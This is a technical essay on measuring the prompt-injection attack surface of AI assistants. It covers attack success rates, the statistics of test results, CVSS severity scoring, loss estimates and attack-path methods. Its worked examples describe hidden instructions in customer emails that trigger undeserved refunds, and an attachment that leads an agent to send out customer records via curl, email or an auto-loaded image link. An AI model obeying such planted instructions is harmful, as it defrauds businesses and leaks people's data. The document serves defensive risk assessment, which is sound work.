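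A test may be called adaptive even if the attacker adapted to a different model from the one under test. In the coding test, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then tried them on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might achieve a success rate above 0.56%. OpenAI's internal figures raise a similar concern because OpenAI trains and tests its models against the same automated attacker, GPT-Red. Even if every target had the 0.21% rate that OpenAI found for indirect attacks on Astra, an attacker making 15 attempts would succeed at least once only about 3% of the time. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, the figure was 8.5%.

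Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality because the test attacker can practise on the scenarios and gets many attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection each time they try. The argument is reasonable for a company's private assistant with unusual tools. It is less convincing for a widely sold product, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own copy without the victim noticing. The shop falls in between, because a customer can't see its system prompt or tools but can send emails and study the replies.

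### When no attack succeeds

With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Testers would often see this result if the true success rate were low but above zero, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats it as a possible solution to the problem.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, used earlier for the hand-checked sample of emails, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

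(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. For the shop, which receives 40 hostile emails a month, a 1% success rate would cost up to 60 dollars a month.

The result also depends on what counts as a separate trial. The browser test had 129 environments with ten attempts in each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives a limit of 3/1,290, or about 0.23%, per attempt. But attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 environments. It is therefore safer to count each environment once and quote a limit of 3/129, or about 2.3%, for the share of environments in which ten attempts would produce a success.

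Neither limit covers attacks unlike those in the sample. The formula assumes that the tested attacks are a random draw from the attacks the system will face. Testers can't make such a draw, because no list of future attacks exists and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Suppose 300 test emails all contain written instructions and all fail. If the assistant also opens attached images, the test doesn't measure how often instructions hidden in a picture would succeed, and they might work every time. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 0% of the time in coding but 17.8% of the time through a graphical interface, so a clean result at one entry point can't be assumed to hold at another.

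In a different test, Astra never attacked the two decoy services that testers had planted near difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI similarly cautions that this zero rate provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Small samples can mislead even when some attacks succeed. Dehghantanha suggests about 100 trials for each type of attack and, as an example of a release rule, blocking any version whose UAR rises by more than two percentage points. One hundred trials are too few for that rule. If the old and new versions both had a true rate of 5%, the rule would block about one release in five by chance for each type of attack. A company that tested eight types would block most of its harmless updates.

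### Choosing a value for the metric

The analyst should estimate p as a range for each kind of attacker and describe what that attacker knows and can do. A single benchmark score is a poor estimate, because the same model can have an attack success rate of 0.2% in one test and 3.7% in another. Exploit maturity, which OWASP's scoring system for AI agents uses as a stand-in for probability, is also a poor estimate, because an attack known to work may succeed often or rarely.

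The shop might need to consider only two types of attacker. A copyist finds a known attack online and sends it once. A practised fraudster studies the assistant's replies and improves the email over several weeks. If the shop used Opus 5 without additional safeguards, the published rates would suggest a success rate of about 0.2% for the copyist, based on the fixed set, and perhaps 3.7% for the fraudster, based on the browser test. With 40 hostile emails a month and 150 dollars per refund, the expected monthly loss would be 12 dollars if all the emails came from copyists and 222 dollars if all came from fraudsters. These estimates are only starting points, because neither test used the shop's mailbox, instructions or refund tool.

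The shop's own tests should then replace them. Suppose none of 300 known attacks succeeds, but testers who can study the assistant's replies succeed with 12 of 300 emails that they develop separately. The range for the copyist is then 0% to 1%. The fraudster's rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. If the 300 emails were small variations on a few ideas, the true uncertainty would be greater.

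How many of the 40 emails come from each attacker is a matter for the exposure weights. If 36 come from copyists and 4 from fraudsters, the expected loss is between

(36 × 0 + 4 × 0.023) × 150 = about 14 dollars

and

(36 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.069) × 150 = about 95 dollars per month.

The copyists account for most of the upper figure, although no known attack succeeded in the tests. Testing more known attacks could therefore narrow the range more than further work on the fraudster's rate.

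In Anthropic's coding tests, detectors that inspect incoming text reduced the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. The lower rate already includes the detectors' effect, so also subtracting the items they catch from the exposure weight would count that effect twice.

The shop should base its release decision on the upper end of the range for the strongest attacker it expects. If fraudsters sent all 40 emails, the expected loss at a 6.9% success rate would be $414 a month, which is still within a limit of $500.

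## Rating the severity of harm

The shop's loss estimates use an assumed cost of 150 dollars per successful attack because they cover only undeserved refunds. An assistant that can also leak data or delete records can do several kinds of damage, and the analyst has to rate the severity of each.

### Severity depends on the action

The severity of an attack depends on what the system can do. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to pay an invoice. An assistant that can only write summaries will probably produce a bad summary, but one that can pay invoices may lose the company the full amount. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* points out that an agent asked to summarise a message has no need for tools that send, forward or delete email.

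Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems follows the same principle, rating a prompt injection by its security impact. The rating is "critical" if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. Whether the user has to act belongs elsewhere in an attack surface metric, because it affects how often an attack happens, not how much harm it does.

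With a separate term for each harmful action a, entry point i therefore contributes

wᵢ × Σₐ pᵢₐ × sₐ

Suppose that 2% of the shop's 40 hostile emails a month produce a refund costing 150 dollars, and 0.5% make the assistant reveal another customer's order history, which costs 30 dollars to put right. The mailbox then contributes

40 × (0.02 × 150 + 0.005 × 30) = 126 dollars per month.

The same two severities apply to planted notes. If attackers can choose the size of the refund, the average loss may differ between entry points, so the analyst should treat small and large refunds as separate actions.

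### Impact in CVSS 4.0

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the six impact ratings in version 4.0, each of which can be High, Low or None. Three cover the vulnerable system's confidentiality (whether data stays private), integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability (whether the system keeps working). The other three cover the same properties in "subsequent systems", meaning anything else that is affected. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, this can include human safety.

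The second group matters most for the shop. An undeserved refund might rate Low for integrity in the payment system, and emailing out the customer database would rate High for confidentiality in the system that stores it. The assistant may keep working normally in both cases, so an analyst who rated only the assistant would miss most of the damage.

Three levels are too few to express the size of a loss, since thefts of 10,000 records and 10 million records can both be rated High. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score measures severity, not risk, and leaves out the vulnerable system's environment. Analysts can add environmental ratings to adapt the score to their own system.

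### Two scores for one Copilot flaw

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Its widely quoted score of 9.3 comes from Microsoft, but the official records, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, also contain a lower score from NIST. Both scores use CVSS 3.1, which has a single set of impact ratings and a scope field that records whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

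| Field | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality impact | High | High |
| Integrity impact | Low | None |
| Availability impact | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Impact score | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Exploitability score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, set out how version 3.1 calculates impact. None counts as 0, Low as 0.22 and High as 0.56, and the three ratings combine into

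L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The impact score is 6.42 × L if the scope is unchanged, and 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵ if it has changed. NIST's ratings give L = 0.56 and an impact of 3.6. Microsoft's ratings give L of about 0.66 (1 − 0.44 × 0.78) and an impact of 4.7.

Changing only the integrity rating raises NIST's base score from 7.5 to 8.2, and changing only the scope raises it to 8.6. The record does not explain either choice. Its one-line description mentions only information disclosure, which fits NIST's integrity rating. The scope depends on whether the scorer treats Copilot and the company's mail and files as one system or several.

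CVSS version 4.0 drops the scope field and rates subsequent systems separately, but a scorer still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2025) records that scorers disagree about scope elsewhere too.

In *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists only the 9.3 score, so a reader may never learn that the scorers disagreed. A company that fixes critical flaws first would prioritize this one differently depending on which score it saw.

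The impact scores, 4.7 and 3.6, are the relevant numbers for an attack surface metric, because the base score also includes exploitability, which the exposure weight and exploitation probability already cover.

### Losses in money

Money avoids the problem of levels. Dehghantanha proposes a measure in dollars called Cost-Exploit Susceptibility (CES), the expected cost of everything an agent does over T steps while an attacker is trying to exploit it:

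CES = E[Σₜ c(aₜ)], for t = 1 to T

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t and c is its price. Dehghantanha recommends also reporting a worst case and a figure with rate limits in place. Suppose an attacker traps an agent in a loop that makes 1,000 paid model calls an hour at 2 cents each. The loop costs 20 dollars an hour, and a limit of 200 calls an hour reduces that to 4 dollars.

As defined, c covers only API calls, computing, storage and outgoing data. This suits attacks that run up a victim's bills, but it misses most of the harm from theft and fraud. If the shop's cloud provider charges 10 cents to send a gigabyte, the theft of a one-gigabyte customer database adds 10 cents to the CES. An undeserved refund of 150 dollars adds only the price of one call to the payment service.

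An analyst can add these losses to c, but should not use the resulting CES as the severity s. The CES already accounts for how often the attacker succeeds, so multiplying it by the exploitation probability would count success twice. With these losses included, the CES is closer to a whole row of the sum, which is the expected loss from one kind of attacker over a set period.

The analyst estimates the severity, s, by adding up the costs of one successful attack. For a refund obtained by an attacker, these are the payment and the staff time to investigate it. For a data leak, they may include legal advice, notifying customers, fines and lost business, and the estimate may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A wide range in dollars is more useful than a precise score on a scale without units, because the range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

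### Tool weights by reversibility

A developer who can't quantify the harm from each action can at least ask whether someone could undo the action. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* sorts tools into three levels of reversibility and gives each level a weight.

| Level | Tools | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read-only, or with effects only on the agent's working state | Search, read, summarise | 0 |
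| Medium | Make reversible or limited changes to the user's data | Create a draft, move a file | 1 |
| High | Irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value | Send email, delete, pay | 4 |

Two people labelled the tools independently. They disagreed about whether creating a draft was low or medium severity, and whether updating a calendar event could be high severity if it moved a legal deadline. They settled each dispute by choosing the higher level, because underrating a tool can expose a dangerous one and the only effect of overrating it is an extra authorisation check.

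The weights help the software choose between ways of completing a task. It multiplies the total risk weight by a setting that reflects how cautious the operator wants to be, then adds the number of steps. With that setting at 2, a one-step deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and three read-only steps score 3, so the software prefers the longer route. The paper describes 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium-risk ones, although 3 would also do this. It acknowledges that the exact value is not important for its purpose.

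This imprecision matters more when the weights are used to estimate losses. The shop's tools for sending replies and paying refunds would both score 4, although one can cost the shop far more than the other. Capping refunds at 20 dollars would reduce the loss from each attack but leave the weight at 4.

A weight of zero causes a different problem in a formula that multiplies. Reading a customer's file scores 0 on its own, but it is the first step in leaking that file. The paper notes that its levels do not capture how harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. The analyst should therefore rate the complete harmful action, such as sending out private data, rather than each tool involved.

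### A study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether existing scales can distinguish between attacks on language models. They used eight published attacks of each of seven types, including prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. They scored all 56 attacks on four scales.

| Scale | What the scorer rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
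| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability | Average out of 10 |
| CVSS 3.1 | Ease of exploitation, scope and three kinds of impact | Score from 0 to 10 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 15 factors, including the attacker's skill and damage to reputation | Likelihood multiplied by impact |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | State of exploitation, usefulness to attackers, technical impact and public safety | One of four priorities, from "defer" to "immediate" |

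Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, scored each factor, and the researchers averaged the results. They also read the systems' reasoning and questioned any that seemed to have misunderstood a factor.

Some factors hardly varied. In CVSS, the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. In SSVC, 53 attacks had a proof of concept, meaning a public demonstration but no known active use. DREAD damage scores were mostly 7, 8 or 9, and within five of the seven types their standard deviation was less than 10% of the mean. Attack complexity varied more than the other CVSS factors, and OWASP scores also varied somewhat more because the scale has a wider range of values.

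Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing scales are inadequate for attacks on language models. They recommend adding harms specific to these models, details of the target system, attack success rates and more levels for each factor.

Some of the uniformity may come from the scorers. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP scores until the researchers asked it to distinguish between them. The CVSS and OWASP ratings also contradict each other. PAIR, an automated jailbreak, is rated Low for confidentiality and High for integrity under CVSS, but 8 out of 10 for confidentiality and 1 for integrity under OWASP.

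The researchers checked their method on nine known software flaws, and the AI systems' combined CVSS ratings fully matched the official ones for seven. Those official ratings had been public for years, so the systems may have reproduced them from their training data.

A factor can be correct even if it varies little. If nearly all attacks on language models arrive over a network, "network" is the right answer. The field still helps separate these attacks from flaws that require physical access to a computer.

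The study's larger problem is that it mostly scored techniques without specifying a target system. Scorers who don't know which tools the model can use can only guess at the damage from a prompt injection, and they are likely to make similar guesses. All eight prompt injections received High for integrity and None for availability, and seven received Low for confidentiality. Their CVSS impact scores come to between 3.6 and 4.7, while their base scores range from 5.9 to 9.3, mainly because some attacks are easier to carry out than others. An analyst who used those base scores as severities would mostly be measuring ease of attack.

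Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) partly solve this in *LLM in the Middle* by giving each threat a severity level and recording which kinds of system it applies to.

### Harms the scales leave out

Mansour Bahar and Wazan also object that the scales focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while many attacks on language models spread misinformation, produce biased output or erode trust. This is a fair criticism of CVSS, which has no field for these harms. It applies less to the OWASP scale, which includes damage to reputation, or to SSVC, which includes public safety.

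A security metric can reasonably leave such harms out if its designers disclose the omission. Otherwise, readers may take a low total to mean that the system is safe in every respect. Microsoft assesses content-related problems separately from security flaws, under its principles for responsible AI. Combining them in one number would require weighting, say, a biased answer against a stolen password, and few operators could defend the weights they chose.

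Whether a severity rating excludes misinformation should depend on the consequences of the attack, not its form. If a planted document makes a shop's AI assistant promise customers refunds that the policy doesn't allow, and the shop honours the promises, the misinformation has cost the shop money and should be counted in the total. Excluding misinformation is also harder to justify for a system whose main purpose is to inform, such as one that answers medical questions, because a wrong answer may be the most serious harm an attacker can cause there.

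### How the numbers change the order

As with systems X and Y earlier, the numbers assigned to severity levels can decide which system looks worse. If one system has two medium harms a month and another has one high harm, the second gets the worse total only if a high harm counts for more than twice as much as a medium one.

| Values for low, medium and high | Two medium harms | One high harm | Worse system |
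|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | The one with two medium harms |
| 1, 10, 100 | 20 | 100 | The one with one high harm |

The result depends on the ratio of the high value to the medium value. A set of n medium harms outranks one high harm only if the high value is less than n times the medium value.

The reversibility weights have the same weakness. The researchers say that a weight of 3 or 5 for high-risk tools would give the same results as 4 if the operator adjusted the caution setting to match. But their weighted attack surface adds up the weights of the visible tools without using that setting, so four medium tools, which score 4 in total, score more than one high-risk tool with a weight of 3 but less than one with a weight of 5.

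CVSS impact scores are unsuitable for adding, even though they have decimals. Under version 3.1, with unchanged scope, a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability has an impact of 5.9, and a High rating for confidentiality alone has an impact of 3.6. The formula makes the first about 1.6 times as severe as the second, but the first might cost a company ten times as much, or even less than the second. OWASP's AIVSS builds on CVSS scores, so it has the same problem.

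An analyst who can't price the harms can ask the operator how many instances of one harm are as bad as one instance of another. The shop's owner might consider 30 leaked order histories as bad as one deletion of all the order records, and five misdirected replies as bad as one leaked order history. One deletion should then be as bad as 150 misdirected replies. If the owner says 40 when asked to compare those two directly, at least one of the three answers needs revising. Once the answers agree, the analyst can use a price for any one of the harms to convert the whole scale into dollars.

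### Rare, very large losses

The cost of the same harmful action can also vary widely from one occasion to the next. Suppose the shop estimates the cost of a stolen customer database as follows.

| Share of thefts | Loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | $20,000 |
| 9% | $200,000 |
| 1% | $5,000,000 |

The mean loss is 0.9 × 20,000 + 0.09 × 200,000 + 0.01 × 5,000,000 = 86,000 dollars. This is more than four times the loss in a typical theft, and the rarest case accounts for 58% of the mean. If the shop expects 0.001 thefts a month, its expected monthly loss is 86 dollars when calculated from the mean and 20 dollars when calculated from the typical loss.

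| Severity used | Loss per theft | Multiplied by 0.001 thefts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $20,000 | $20 |
| Mean | $86,000 | $86 |
| 95th percentile | $200,000 | $200 |
| Worst case | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |

Only the mean severity gives an expected loss. Using the worst case would put the system far over a limit of 500 dollars a month, because it means counting every theft as the most expensive kind. An analyst who uses a CVSS score as the severity risks the same error, since FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines the base score by the reasonable worst-case impact. Multiplying that score by the chance of any successful attack exaggerates the risk from actions that usually do little harm but are occasionally disastrous.

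The mean matters because it includes rare, very large losses, but those losses also make it hard to estimate. A sample of 50 past thefts has about a 60% chance of containing none of the 5-million-dollar cases, in which case its average would be about 36,000 dollars. The analyst should therefore estimate the largest losses separately rather than rely on an average of recorded incidents.

The mean also doesn't show whether the shop could survive the loss. The expected loss of 86 dollars a month includes a 1 in 100,000 chance each month of losing 5 million dollars, which might close the business. A high percentile can reveal a loss that large, but the 95th percentile here is only 200,000 dollars, far below the largest loss.

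Percentiles also can't be added across rows. Suppose two independent harms each have a 4% chance of costing 100,000 dollars in a year. The 95th percentile is zero for each, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the total is 100,000 dollars. An analyst who wants a percentile has to calculate it for the system's total loss.

The shop should use the mean loss in the sum and report the largest plausible loss beside it, with a rough estimate of its probability. It can also set a separate limit on the largest loss. For example, if the software lets the assistant open only one customer's record per task, a single hijacked task can no longer leak the whole database, which reduces the largest loss even if nobody can say how likely that leak was.

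## Combining the parts into a result

The shop can now estimate an exposure weight, an exploitation probability and a severity for each way an attacker could harm it. The simplest method multiplies the three and adds up the products, as in the earlier examples. Other methods count only the most dangerous entry point, or follow the steps an attacker has to complete. The choice of method can change which of two systems looks worse and which defence looks worth buying.

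### The OpenClaw formula

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, read files and send messages. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, define its attack surface as a sum over entry points such as network ports, tool interfaces and the mechanism for installing skills:

A = Σᵢ Pᵢ × Iᵢ × γᵢ × λᵢ

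| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| P, probability | Share of test attacks that succeed, for an attacker of stated capability |
| I, impact | Share of the system's resources, credentials and other objects that a successful attacker can reach |
| γ, privilege gain | The system's privilege score after the attack divided by its score before |
| λ, persistence | How long the opening is likely to last before a fix or an update closes it |

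The privilege score rises with the number of credentials an attacker could use and with the logarithm of the number of available actions, so the twentieth action adds less than the second. All four terms are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An entry point with P = 0.3, I = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 adds 0.03 to the total.

P is the exploitation probability. I and γ together stand in for severity, and λ covers part of the exposure weight, because an opening that lasts longer lets in more hostile items. The formula has no term for the number of hostile items, so a mailbox that receives one hostile email a year can score the same as one that receives a thousand. I and γ also overlap. An attack that exposes more passwords raises both, so the formula partly counts the same harm twice.

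The privilege ratio is hard to rescale to between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when an attack gains no privilege and exceeds 1 when the attack gains some, and the paper gives no rule for rescaling it. A hostile email that triggers a refund uses a tool the shop's assistant already has, so its ratio is 1. If the analyst rescales "no gain" to 0, the refund adds nothing to the total. If the analyst divides every ratio by the largest one in the system, say 4, the refund gets 0.25, which falls to 0.125 when an unrelated tool raises the largest ratio to 8.

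Jamshidi and colleagues report no value for A itself. They do report its entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread over the entry points:

H = −Σᵢ qᵢ × log qᵢ

where qᵢ is entry point i's share of the total. Entropy was 0.42 in ordinary use, 0.71 under prompt injection and 0.55 with defences in place. The authors interpret the rise as risk spreading over several internal boundaries. If they used natural logarithms, 0.71 is about the value for two equally risky entry points, which is a modest spread.

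Entropy can rise even as a system becomes more secure. Suppose that two entry points contribute 90 and 10 dollars of expected loss, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Reducing the larger loss to 10 dollars removes 80% of the total but raises the entropy to 0.69. Entropy can help a developer decide whether to concentrate on one entry point or several, but only when considered together with the total expected loss.

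The defences lowered the overall attack success rate by 10 percentage points. They also lowered a separate risk score by 0.15 for attacks that tell the model to adopt a new role, but that score rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions. The overall improvement is therefore a poor guide for an assistant that mainly reads email, where hidden instructions are the main concern.

### A total that is not a probability

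Since each entry point adds at most 1, A can be as large as n, the number of entry points. Jamshidi and colleagues note this limit and then use a rule that needs a smaller one. OpenClaw can run several agents at once, and under its permissive setting the software executes an action if any agent proposes it. For that setting, they combine the agents' attack surfaces as

A(system) = 1 − Πₘ (1 − Aₘ)

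This is the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so each Aₘ has to lie between 0 and 1. Two agents with an attack surface of 0.5 each give 0.75, but so do two agents with 1.5 each, because (1 − 1.5)² equals (1 − 0.5)². Two agents with 2 each give 0, so the pair with the largest attack surfaces would appear to have none.

Dividing each A by its number of entry points would keep it below 1, but the developer could then improve the score by adding harmless entry points. The more serious problem is that A would still mix probability with harm. An agent that attackers are certain to hijack but that exposes a tenth of the system can score 0.1, and so can an agent with a 10% chance of exposing everything. The analyst should apply the rule to the probabilities alone and account for severity afterwards.

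### When entry points fail together

Even with true probabilities, the rule works only if the events are independent. Suppose an assistant has five entry points, each with a 10% chance of letting an attack succeed in a given month. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if the attacks are independent, but 10% if they always succeed or fail together.

The expected number of successes is 0.5 a month in both cases. If each success is an undeserved refund of 150 dollars, the expected loss is therefore 75 dollars a month, whether the successes arrive singly or five at a time. Dependence changes the expected loss when the harm can happen only once. For a theft that costs 10,000 dollars however many entry points the attacker gets through, the expected loss is about 4,100 dollars if the entry points are independent and 1,000 dollars if they are fully dependent. Adding up the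 expected losses for each entry point would give 5,000 dollars in both cases.

The success rates of attacks through different entry points are likely to be correlated because most assistants send text from all of them to the same model. Wording that makes the model follow instructions in an email may also work in a retrieved document or a tool's reply, and an attacker who finds it can try it everywhere. A new version of the model can expose or protect all the entry points at once.

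The dependence is probably not complete, since filters, formatting and available tools differ between entry points. Suppose that in 8% of months an attacker has wording that works at all five entry points, and that in the other months each has an independent chance of about 2.2%. Each entry point still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is about 18%, much closer to the 10% for complete dependence than to the 41% for independence.

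Testers can estimate the dependence between entry points by trying every attack text at each one. If 10 of 100 texts succeed by email and 10 succeed in retrieved documents, about one text should succeed in both if the results are independent. An overlap of eight would suggest a shared weakness. Testers have to keep the result for each text because they can't calculate the overlap from the two success rates alone.

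Dependence has the opposite effect on layered defences. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a task passed between several agents. At each handoff, the next agent has an 8% chance of requesting wider permissions than the sender has. Without checks, about 49% (1 − 0.92⁸) of tasks with eight handoffs end in an action outside the original authority. A check at every handoff that refuses 95% of such requests lowers this to 3.2%, and a final check that refuses 90% of what remains lowers it to 0.32%.

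Darapaneni and colleagues chose these inputs for illustration, and they acknowledge that a single adversary who controls what enters the chain would break the assumption of independence. Assuming independence overstates both the risk from many entry points and the protection from many defences. If one planted instruction widens the permissions either at every handoff or at none, the unchecked figure is 8% instead of 49%. If the final check misses the same requests as the earlier checks, the result stays at 3.2%, ten times the estimate.

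### Seven agents under test

Jamshidi and colleagues also measured how the compromise rate changes as the number of agents grows, running 800 trials for each configuration. They compared the permissive setting with one that requires a majority of the agents to propose the same action. The table compares their results with the rates expected if agents were compromised independently, each at the 24% rate they measured for a single agent.

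| Agents | Any agent suffices, reported | Any agent suffices, independent | Majority needed, reported | Majority needed, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 41% | 9% |
| 7 | 86% | 85% | 48% | 6% |

The permissive results match independence to within about a percentage point. The majority results differ greatly from it, and no amount of dependence between agents can explain them if each agent makes an unsafe proposal in 24% of trials. Seven such agents make an average of 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 unsafe proposals per trial. If at least four agents made unsafe proposals in 48% of trials, the average would have to be at least 4 × 0.48 = 1.92.

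The agents may have been easier to compromise than the 24% rate implies. Elsewhere, the paper reports attack success rates of 37% for GPT-5.2, 35% for Llama-4-Maverick and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, the three models used. If each of three agents ran on a different one of these models, at least one would fail in 72% of trials if their failures were independent, and in 37% if their failures overlapped as much as possible. The reported 57% lies between the two, so it supports substantial dependence if the reader starts from these rates, but independence if the reader starts from 24%.

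The comparison still supports requiring a majority, since the reported rate was lower at every size above one agent, but it does not justify relying on the agents to disagree. Under majority voting, independent agents with a 24% rate would become safer as their number grew, but the reported rates doubled.

### Distance from input to action

A path method follows an attack step by step instead of treating each entry point as a separate chance. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a simple one, Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED). The analyst draws a graph in which each node is a stage of the system and each arrow shows that one stage can influence another. PED is the number of arrows on the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action, and a higher number means more barriers.

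In the shop, the shortest route runs from the mailbox to the model and then to the refund tool, so the PED is 2. If staff have to approve each refund, the PED is 3. If the software blocks every route from customer text to the refund tool, including the one through the assistant's notes, there is no distance to measure.

The PED is useful for spotting a new shortcut after a change to the system, but it counts every step as equally hard. A program that converts an email to another format adds as much distance as a careful human approver. A two-step route with success rates of 10% and 20% works 2% of the time, while a three-step route with a 90% success rate at each step works 73% of the time, yet the PED ranks the three-step route as safer.

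Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow the analyst to give the arrows different lengths. A good choice is the negative logarithm of the chance that the step succeeds once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest route is then the one most likely to succeed. With natural logarithms, the two-step route has a length of 3.9 and the three-step route 0.3. Neither version reflects how many routes there are or how much harm they lead to.

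### The best route to each objective

Some harms require the attacker to achieve several things, and a single line of arrows is poorly suited to showing them. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works backwards from a harm. The analyst splits the harm into objectives the attacker must achieve, lists the routes to each objective, and rates each route low, moderate or high. The rating combines the attacker's skill with the chance that existing controls fail.

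Each objective takes the rating of its easiest route, because the attacker can choose which route to use. The harm takes the rating of its hardest objective, because the attacker must achieve all of them. The analyst then combines this rating, the lowest of the objectives' highest ratings, with the impact.

In the paper's example, a developer uses OpenClaw to answer support email for a booking platform. A malicious customer sends an attachment with hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attacker has to take control of the agent and then get the data out of the system. The attacker can achieve the second objective in several ways, including through the command-line program curl, an outgoing email, or an image link that the developer's Telegram app opens automatically, passing on any data written into the address.

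| Controls | Taking control | Getting data out | Overall likelihood | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox with no network access | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, list of permitted email recipients and filter on outgoing links | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox stops curl but not the email tool, which runs outside it, or the image link. Closing one route doesn't lower the risk while an equally easy one stays open. Once all the routes out are hard to use, the risk drops to 3, although the agent is as easy to hijack as before. This result is useful to a developer who can't make the model more resistant but can control where it sends data.

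The scores are consistent with rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplying the two, which can never give zero. In another scenario, the agent corrupts booking records by mistake, with no attacker involved. Giving it read-only access to the database makes this impossible, yet the risk score only falls from 6 to 3. The scores therefore don't show whether the developer has made a harm impossible or merely unlikely.

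Taking the easiest route to each objective and then the hardest objective gives the correct probability of achieving them all if all the steps succeed or fail together. Otherwise the result can be too high or too low. Suppose one objective has a single route with a 20% chance of success and the other has a single route with a 50% chance. The rule gives a 20% chance of achieving both, but the chance is 10% if the routes are independent. If the first objective instead has three routes at 20% each, and all the routes are independent, the chance of achieving it is about 49% and the chance of achieving both is about 24%, but the rule still gives 20%.

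Van hamme and colleagues accept that the rule may understate risk when several moderate routes interact. They ask analysts to look at all feasible routes, not only the easiest one, though they do not combine them into a single number.

### Attack-defence trees for a hospital assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies the same two operations to CVSS scores instead of ratings. An attack-defence tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it below, and defences attached to the steps they hinder. Nagaraja and Bahsi give each step the CVSS 3.1 exploitability score of a similar published flaw in other software. They use the highest score where the attacker can choose between steps and the lowest where the attacker needs every step.

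Impact is counted only once, at the attacker's goal. A stolen login can lead to a leak of records or to false medical advice, so assigning harm to the login itself would count the same harm more than once. The same rule makes sense for any metric that follows attack paths.

The example is an assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. It covers three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them. To interfere with medical procedures by prompt injection, an attacker first needs control over the model's input, and the tree lists five ways to get it.

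| Way to control the input | Exploitability | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | 0.90 |

The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding the impact of 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10. If the hospital protects only users' computers, the attacker turns to the next easiest way in and the score falls to 6.5. Hardening all five ways in lowers it to 5.3. Also requiring human approval for important actions leaves it at 5.3, because the earlier step still has the lowest score on the path.

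Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage, since it helps the hospital avoid paying twice. But it may also lead the hospital to reject a useful defence, because if the steps are even partly independent, making the second one harder lowers the chance that an attacker completes both.

The trees show choke points, parts of the system through which many attacks pass. Prompt injection appears under all three goals, and weak authentication is among the preconditions of 10 of the 15 scored branches. But fixing a shared weakness does not always block the branches that share it. All seven branches for cutting off access have the same five preconditions, any one of which is enough. If the hospital fixed authentication, attackers would still have unlimited access to the input interfaces, which also scores 3.89, so the score would not change. To block those seven branches, the hospital would have to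 deal with all five preconditions.

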